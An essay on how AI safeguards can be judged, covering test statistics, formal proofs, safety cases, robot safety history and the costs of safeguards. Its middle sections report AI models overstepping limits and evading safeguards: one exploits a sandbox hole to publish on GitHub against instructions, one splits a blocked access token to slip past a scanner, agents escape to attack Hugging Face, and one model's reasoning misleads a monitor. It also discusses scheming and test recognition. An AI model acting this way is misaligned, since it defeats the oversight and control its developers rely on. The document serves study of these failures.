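OpenAI and Anthropic have both rebuilt their safeguards and say the new ones are stronger. A bank or hospital that wants to use their models needs a way to judge these claims. Engineers can test a safeguard and count its failures. They can also prove mathematically that it meets its specification, or write out the whole argument for relying on it so that others can challenge each step.

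### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a safeguard fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ times an hour, and its failures are independent of each other. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that $\lambda$ is zero, but she can rule out rates that would have made a clean record unlikely. By the usual 95 per cent standard, she looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

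$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works for separate attempts. The 70 failed attacks on RuleGraph, the robot planner, were compatible with a success rate of about 4 per cent (3/70).

Performance level e, the strictest grade for a robot's safety function, allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If no failures occur, the bound $3/n$ falls to $10^{-7}$ after 30 million hours of operation. One machine would need about 3,400 years to run that long, and a thousand machines would need just under three and a half years. If one of them failed, the bound would rise to about $4.7/n$, and the trial would need 47 million hours.

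Robot makers don't wait that long. They test switches and relays in large numbers, then calculate a circuit's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts and the way they are connected. This works because a relay behaves much the same in the circuit as on the test bench. A neural network has no parts like that, so nobody can look up failure rates for its layers and calculate how often the network will miss a person behind a casting.

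Software agents are quicker to test, since a company can run thousands of trials overnight, but it may also run the agent far more often in use than in testing. A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the company runs the agent 100,000 times a day, that bound allows up to 300 failures a day.

The shortage of evidence has held back autonomous machines for some time. MIRI quoted a 2010 US Air Force report which said that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems. The Air Force lacked a way to verify them, so it could certify only fairly low levels of autonomy for use.

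### When the tests aren't a fair sample

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble later use. Suppose one request in a million gets past a filter. A tester who sends 100,000 random requests has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and her bound of 3 in 100,000 is correct for ordinary customers. It does not hold for an attacker who finds a request that gets through and sends it every time.

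A company can hire its own attackers, but it's hard to turn their results into a number. A partial remedy is to have two teams attack separately and compare their lists of flaws. Suppose the first team finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everybody to find, and those are the ones a skilled attacker would use.

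OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its new barriers before it resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

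Retraining causes a different problem because the failure-free record is from the old version. Suppose a company runs a learned safeguard on 1,000 robots and retrains it every week. Each version runs for a total of 168,000 hours before it is replaced. Even with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ an hour, which reaches only level a, the weakest grade. The old record is still some evidence about the new version, since the two will often behave alike, but nobody has a general way to calculate how much weight to give it.

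A model may also recognise that it is in a test. If it recognises a fraction $q$ of the test runs and behaves better in those, only the remaining runs are informative about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of tests ($q = 0.9$), 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no amount of testing gives a bound. Testers often estimate $q$ from the model's written reasoning, but Anthropic cautions that language models don't always write down everything they are thinking.

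### What the laboratories' tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had it compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to publish on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published its results there. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles, and a ten-minute test of this one would have shown nothing unusual.

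In another case, a scanner blocked the model's use of an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it ran its program. OpenAI's safeguards judged actions individually, and each of the model's actions could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had caught neither failure. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating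 seems partly due to luck.

On 20 July 2026, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It also reported no serious circumvention in its internal deployment of one model since restoring access several weeks earlier. The attack, however, came from separate cybersecurity tests that ran without the usual monitors.

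Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September, after studying its own models' breaches. It reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

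Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real network, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 appears to have done. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

Anthropic learned more by rerunning the incidents from chosen points and changing the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack in the original incident after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. A tester with only the original record would have overestimated how reliably the model would stop.

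Monitors need the same kind of testing. One new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents.

A failure that the developers haven't seen before tests a monitor better than a replay of a past incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports both kinds of test for OpenAI's expanded monitoring. In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In September, when a model reached the internet through a new gap, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. The September result is a single case, though, and staff then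 took more than two hours to stop the run.

### What a proof guarantees

A proof can cover every case at once. Take the bank's program that limits the payment agent to £50,000 a day, and let it handle one request at a time. If the running total is $s$ and the next request is for $p$, the program pays only when

$$s + p \le 50{,}000,$$

and then adds $p$ to the total. The total starts at zero, and no step can take it over the limit. It therefore stays within the limit whatever the agent requests, in any order. A tester could try requests for years without covering every sequence.

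Proofs about larger programs work in a similar way but take far more effort. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel. This is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the memory. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who presented the proof in 2009, first wrote a specification of everything the kernel was allowed to do. They then proved that

$$\text{behaviours of the code} \subseteq \text{behaviours the specification allows}.$$

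If no permitted behaviour lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission, the code can't either. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. Ordinary use had uncovered 16 defects before the main verification work began, and the verification uncovered another 144.

The proof assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. Later work extended it to the compiled program, but it still relied on the processor working correctly. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they weren't allowed to access. A proof about a program's instructions can't rule out such a leak, because the fault is in the hardware that runs them.

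DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested verified software against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Early in the programme, professional hackers took control of an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird. Engineers then rebuilt its software in separate compartments, using seL4 to keep them apart. The hackers returned with access to one compartment and failed to reach the rest in six weeks. In a test flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, malicious software attacked from the camera system and an infected USB stick. It compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight's safety.

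HACMS is encouraging for securing machines that learn, because nobody had to verify the software that the hackers already controlled. An engineer could put a learned controller in such a compartment and be confident that it couldn't rewrite the emergency stop. But the kernel only enforces the boundaries, so a hacked camera can still send a false picture through a channel it has permission to use.

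### Checking an agent again after it learns

Learning can invalidate a proof as well as a test record. Diana Spears took up this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Spears looked for quick ways to check whether an agent still obeys its constraints after learning something.

Spears's agents follow plans in the form of finite-state machines, which are diagrams of the situations an agent can be in, with arrows for the steps between them. An agent learns by altering its diagram. Software verifies the plan before the agent starts and again after each alteration. If the new plan breaks a constraint, the agent has to repair the plan. Checking a whole plan every time can be slow, so Spears proved that some kinds of alteration always preserve certain constraints and need no check. For the others, she developed methods that recheck only what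 the alteration could have affected.

Suppose the payment agent follows such a plan and must never reach "pay" without passing through "approved". If learning removes an arrow, the agent gains no new paths, so the constraint still holds. If learning adds an arrow from "read invoice" to "pay", the agent can skip approval, so the software has to check the paths that use the new arrow. But removing arrows can break a different kind of constraint. If every invoice must eventually get an answer, deleting the only arrow out of "awaiting approval" leaves some invoices there forever.

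The method depends on having a diagram. A training step in a large neural network adjusts billions of numbers together, and nobody can identify which situations that affects. The method is more promising for an agent that writes out its plan in a restricted language before acting, as CaMeL's does, because a checker can examine each plan without understanding the network that wrote it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

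In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model describes how the machine's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of.
- The specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on a probability, that the machine will meet the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check the result.

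The delivery robot from earlier is a small example. Its world model contains a wall, a braking delay of 0.1 s and a braking rate of 2 m/s², and its specification is that the robot never touches the wall. The verifier can then prove that 1.8 m/s is a safe speed 1 m from the wall.

The clearest recent progress has been in producing proofs automatically. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27 per cent of those in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for proofs. This could greatly reduce the effort needed for work like seL4's. But the benchmark didn't test writing a specification or building a world model, which are the hardest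 parts of verifying an agent that acts in the outside world.

Proving properties of the networks themselves is going more slowly. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) found that formal verification has serious problems with scale and often can't handle semantic properties, which depend on what something means. For example, a verifier can't prove that an agent will never send an email that reveals a trade secret until somebody has defined "trade secret" mathematically.

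### A proof about the model and not the world

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies only to the world model, which may not match the real world. If the model assumes a dry floor, the delivery robot could hit the wall on a wet one even though the proof is valid. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson similarly argued that the physical and social world is far too complicated to model well enough to get strong guarantees about the threats that matter most.

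One reply is to put the uncertainty into the model. The verifier can assume the wet-floor braking rate throughout, which makes the robot slower but keeps the proof valid on a wet floor. Another is to monitor the assumptions during operation. The robot could measure its braking every time it slows down and switch to its backup controller if the rate falls below the one in the proof. Defenders of proofs can also point out that tests depend on assumptions about the world too, and that a proof at least requires people to write theirs down.

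These replies work when somebody has thought of the assumption and a sensor can check it. Even then, the sensor may be wrong, which could explain why the safety filter that Wilkinson and colleagues tested let some collisions through despite its mathematical guarantee. If a software agent affects the world mainly through people, the assumptions would have to cover how those people react, which no sensor measures. The objection therefore seems right about open-ended agents, but it is much weaker against the bank's daily cap, because the cap's world model contains little more than a sum of money.

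### Machines that prove their successors safe

A machine that redesigns itself faces a further obstacle, which comes from logic. Suppose it accepts a new version only if it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the new version is safe. The new version will work in the same way and act whenever $T$ proves an action safe. To approve it, the machine has to show that anything $T$ proves to be safe really is safe. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", it needs to prove

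$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ about safety.

Löb's theorem prevents any useful formal system $T$ from proving that everything it proves is true. According to the theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is provable in $T$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$. Suppose $\varphi$ is "deleting all the backups is safe". If $T$ can prove that its own proof of this statement would be trustworthy, then it can prove the statement, whether or not it is true. If $T$ could do this for every statement, a machine that relied on $T$ would approve anything.

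The machine can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker formal system than its own. But each generation's system is then weaker than the last, which is a problem for Yampolskiy's challenge of staying safe over thousands of generations. MIRI reports that toy models of self-modifying machines run into this problem and a related one, the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, a machine that must eventually press a button proves that its successor will press it, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every later version does the same, and none of them ever presses the button.

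People can avoid the problem in logic by using the same outside checker for every generation. No version has to trust its own reasoning, because approval comes from a program that people have examined and the machine can't alter. The world model would still be a weakness. If each generation's proof has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a false assumption, the chance that at least one proof does so within 3,000 generations is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95 per cent.

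### Safety cases

Justifying the use of a machine takes more than a test record or a proof, because somebody has to explain why the evidence applies. A safety case gives that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines it as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The same paper cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that runs from a main goal through supporting goals and arguments down to the evidence.

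A safety case for the payment agent might start from the goal that the agent can't cost the company more than £50,000 in any 24 hours, given the accounts and tools it has now. The argument is that money can leave only through the bank's check, so losses stay within the cap if the check works and the agent can neither avoid it nor change it. This gives three claims to support:

| Claim | Evidence |
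|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the check | A list of every credential the agent can read, and failed attempts to pay by other routes |
| The check never approves more than £50,000 | The proof about the running total |
| The agent can't change the check | Permission records, and a week of failed attempts by hired attackers |

A reviewer can now look for gaps. The proof assumes that the program handles one request at a time, so she asks the bank whether it ever runs two copies and learns that it does at busy times. If both copies read a total of £10,000 and each approves a payment of £30,000, the company pays out £70,000 in all. She also notices that the total resets at midnight, so the agent could pay £50,000 just before and another £50,000 just after. The proof contains no error in either case, but the evidence doesn't support the claim the company wanted to make.

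Doubts about the claims add up. If the company has up to 5 per cent doubt about each of the three, its doubt about the whole case could be as high as 15 per cent. A case for a general-purpose model might need a hundred claims. If the company has 1 per cent doubt about each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are true is about 37 per cent.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work on safety assurance at the University of York. They mainly criticize the research on AI safety cases that laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute draw on. Researchers justify this work by the success of safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that the research has left out much of what made those safety cases succeed, and that the justification fails if the methods don't carry over.

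Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and often answer that testers found nothing wrong with it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case with the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step in the argument. An AI developer would similarly have to explain what it did about dangerous material in the training data, and whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read.

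They also find faults in how the arguments work. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim. Other papers count only catastrophes as harm, setting thresholds such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that scale. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already built.

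They recommend that developers keep a log of hazards, record what they did about each one, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. British regulation already has a test for remaining risk, which must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Further precautions are required unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The criticism of timing seems fair, and a named owner would fill one of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' published plans. The British test is less helpful for the largest risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and they suggest the test as a way to avoid this problem. But if the harm has no limit, it's hard to see how any cost of preventing it could be disproportionate.

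Better procedure also can't supply missing evidence. As an example of reducing risk, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method meant to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the method cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Those figures come from tests, and a model that had only become better at recognising tests could produce much the same drop.

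### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

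The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on the guidelines, describes how people would examine them. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately begin a plan to pause every run that relies on the case.

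Some of the guidelines address weaknesses in testing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. The programs that grade a model should not see its reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide what a monitor would look for. If a developer could guarantee that a model recognised no more than 20 per cent of tests, at least 8,000 of 10,000 clean tests would be ones it had not recognised. That guarantee would require measuring recognition accurately, which is hard because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

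The proposal partly answers the complaint from York, since it requires an argument during development, not just before release. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

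In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but does not think that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known risks, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is more critical of using safety cases to decide when AI development should stop. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval. He also objects that such schemes block only the release of dangerous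 models, like a driver who brakes only near the edge of a cliff.

The point about release applies less to OpenAI's September guidelines, which allow a training run to be stopped. The point about evidence is harder to answer. The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a strict reviewer who received no convincing case would refuse permission. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company has said that its present documents only aim towards a full safety case.

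Some outside review has begun. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside the company for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
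3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about tests could be wrong if models recognise when they are being tested. The claim about internal use depends on how many sessions Apollo can examine and whether it would notice an attempt. The claim about monitors has a known counterexample, in which Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to miss a problem. Apollo plans to publish two reports that list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

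## Why adoption has been slow

In their 1994 paper, Weld and Etzioni predicted that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. If they were right, developers would have a strong commercial reason to treat safety as a design requirement, because unsafe agents wouldn't sell.

So far the prediction looks wrong. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This was about a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says that by early April its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring. AI companies are unusually keen users of agents, so these examples don't describe society as a whole. But these companies also know more than anyone else about how agents fail, and they still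 use them heavily.

OpenAI paused some of its work in August, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Neither is close to a rejection of agents, though Weld and Etzioni could reply that rejection takes time. Their prediction would be more plausible if the people who decide to use an agent were also the people it might harm, but Hugging Face never chose to use the agents that attacked it.

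### How robots came to have safety standards

Industrial robots also spread through American workplaces long before the country had a safety standard for them. A US car plant installed its first robot in 1961, and by 1982 American workplaces had an estimated 6,200, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The first American safety standard for robots, R15.06, is dated June 1986 in the catalogue entry for ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1986). Robotics & Automation News' *RIA partners with OSHA and NIOSH to create unpronounceable robot group* (2017) quotes the president of the Robotic Industries Association, the trade body that developed the standard, calling it the first national standard of its kind.

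In January 1979, a robot arm that fetched parts from storage struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, at a Ford plant in Michigan. His death might seem to be the origin of the standard. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, records that the robot kept working and that nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says Williams was retrieving a part because the robot was too slow. An appeal judgment by Sullivan gives the date as 26 January and says Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction.

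Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered its maker, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. Litton later settled and tried to recover the money from Ford, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1989. That final ruling came three years after the standard, so it can't have prompted it, though the lawsuit itself may have worried other robot makers.

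Federal safety researchers don't seem to have known about Williams at first. In July 1984, a robot pinned a die-casting operator against a steel safety pole, and he died in what the CDC called the first documented robot-related death in the United States. The man had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before the accident, according to *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert issued that December by NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research. The standard appeared 18 months later. But WorkplacePub's *The latest in robot safety standards* dates the trade association's involvement to 1982, so the work may have begun before this death as well.

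*Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, is the best evidence of what people worried about at the time. OSHA feared that injuries would rise as robots spread, and it listed ten recent accidents in Japan, Sweden and the United States. The robot moved erratically in only two of them. In most of the others, someone had reached in to adjust something, free a part or make a repair while the robot still had power. This pattern made a standard much easier to write, because a fence with an interlocked gate would have prevented many of the accidents. AI laboratories may now have the start of a similar list, since several of the 2026 incidents began with a test environment that had an unintended route to the internet.

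OSHA didn't make the standard compulsory but told its inspectors they could use it to evaluate robots. The 75-page 1999 edition set minimum criteria, and American Machinist warned that companies might have to retrofit some equipment. More than 12,000 copies were in circulation by 2005, according to A3's *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety*.

Customers and insurers probably helped too, though there is little evidence of their part in the first standard. Germany's accident insurers publish guidance on safety circuits, and Nelson Shea of Universal Robots describes buyers comparing products against the standard, but both examples come from decades later.

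It is also hard to show how many lives the standard saved. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017, with seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same time, factories worldwide went from installing about 50,000 robots a year to about 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but the deaths are American and the installations worldwide. The count also begins six years after the standard, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, which OSHA had identified as dangerous in 1987.

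### No agreed definition of harm

The robot standard had a clear aim, to stop machines from crushing or striking workers. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a 2025 workshop, reports no single definition of safety for AI. Participants' suggestions ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen", though they agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water causes less trouble in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs care.

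In early work on agent safety, Weld and Etzioni considered engineering an agent's reactions so that it would behave safely without planning. They objected that somebody would have to re-engineer the agent for each user if users had different notions of harm. Today's general-purpose models have far too many users to do that. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adds that nobody can fully identify the capabilities, uses and risks of such a model in advance.

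Robot makers face a similar difficulty and handle it by dividing responsibility. The manufacturer is responsible for the robot arm itself, and the integrator for its use in a particular factory. An AI developer could likewise show that a model's stop command works and that the model can't alter its own logs. The company using the model would set its daily spending limit, so no one would have to define harm for every possible use.

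Ee and colleagues propose a similar approach from cybersecurity. They would list the activities that every developer must carry out, such as controlling access, which they argue protect against threats that nobody has thought of yet. The US standards agency NIST already had a list of about 1,000 detailed security controls in 20 families, but AI had no equivalent when Ee and colleagues wrote in October 2023.

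The weak point is that AI often has no integrator. An employee who connects an agent to her email and the company's accounts has built an application, usually without any assessment. Since harm has no general definition, it seems better to make somebody responsible for each use than to have no requirements.

### What safeguards cost

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If a laboratory uses 100 units of computing, 50 of them on activity it has to monitor, the monitoring needs another 10 units, which raises the total by 10 per cent.

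eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates it. Even if the laboratory monitored everything it ran, the monitors would use 20 units out of 120, or a sixth.

Security work also takes staff away from other work. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began in April, before Anthropic knew that its models had broken into other organisations.

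Those break-ins happened in evaluations, which Anthropic says the work also overlooked, especially ones run by outside companies. A hazard analysis might have directed some of the effort there for very little extra money.

Safeguards take time as well. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays", and in mid-August a significant number of its research tasks were still on hold.

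Developers can answer that accidents are expensive too, but this may not be enough to persuade a company that counts only its own losses. Monitoring that uses 20 per cent extra computing all year costs the equivalent of about ten weeks of the monitored work:

$$0.2 \times 52 \approx 10.4 \text{ weeks}.$$

If the only consequence of an accident for OpenAI is a two-week pause, monitoring has to prevent five accidents a year to be worthwhile for the company. Preventing fewer would be enough if the damage to companies like Hugging Face were counted, but OpenAI doesn't automatically pay for that damage.

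Some of this burden comes from adding safeguards late. OpenAI had to stop its research tasks and review them one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Ee and colleagues recommend dealing with security earlier in development, which software engineers call a "shift left". A developer that had isolated its systems from the start would have had less to rebuild, though continuous monitoring would cost it about the same.

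A spare safeguard can also seem wasteful for years. Ee and colleagues describe a B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and only one of its four safety mechanisms held.

### Waiting while rivals continue

A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Let $H$ be the total damage an accident would do, $\Delta p$ the amount by which waiting reduces its probability, $s$ the share of the damage that the company itself would bear, and $L$ the business it loses by waiting. A company that looks only at its own interests waits if

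$$s\,\Delta p\,H > L.$$

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and a company can make it 10 percentage points less likely by waiting. Waiting prevents $100 million of damage on average. If the company would bear 30 per cent of that damage, waiting saves it $30 million. If waiting also costs it $60 million in lost business, it goes ahead without waiting, even though most of that business would only have moved to a rival.

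Two things could change its decision. If its rivals also wait, it might lose only $10 million by waiting. If a court would make it pay for all the damage, waiting saves it $100 million. Liability worked this way in the Ford case, where Litton had to pay for the death and couldn't pass the bill on.

Anthropic's policy changed in the direction this reasoning predicts. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, which would make $L$ small.

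Competition doesn't rule out every pause, though. OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger, and in August it judged that its unreleased model Astra might have done so. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. Other work continued, so the example shows that a company can make a short, partial pause despite competition, but it is little evidence about whether a company could make a long one.

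At the end of August, Anthropic distinguished between a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions and a whole industry doing so together. It called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide action as soon as possible. The mechanism needs to be lawful because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. It needs to be verifiable because a company that secretly kept training would gain the most from everyone else's restraint.

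*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

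The only commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI made without an agreement doesn't require them to slow down. This fits the view that competition is a real obstacle, but it also fits the less generous view that companies believe "we can't wait alone" because it is convenient. An agreement that outsiders could check would help show which view is right, because a company that really wanted to wait would sign it.

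### What researchers are rewarded for

*Science of Safe AI* says that accuracy has traditionally been the main design requirement for learning algorithms. Researchers can show that a new method is more accurate by reporting a higher score on a public benchmark, but it is much harder to show that a method prevents accidents that haven't happened. The same report argues that companies give safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into money, and concludes that governments should fund academics to work on it. The participants included many academics who would benefit from such funding, but the argument about money is still plausible, because customers notice when an agent finishes more tasks but not when an attack is prevented.

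Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found in *AI Safety for Everyone* that research on safety has nevertheless grown since 2016. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. Any estimate of safety's share of AI research depends heavily on choices like these. Their largest group of papers deals with noisy data and unusual inputs, work that many people would simply call improving a model. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes whether an agent will let people correct it.

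This is roughly the distribution one would expect given the incentives. A model that copes with noisy data is safer and also scores higher on benchmarks, so a researcher gets credit either way. But a model that accepts being switched off gets no extra points on most capability tests.

The review probably understates the amount of work on agents, because it left out most unreviewed papers and all discussion on online forums, where much of the thinking about advanced AI takes place. It also excluded papers specific to a single application, which make up a good deal of practical safety engineering. The review presents the large body of practical work as a reason for optimism, since it shows that AI safety can build on older engineering fields.

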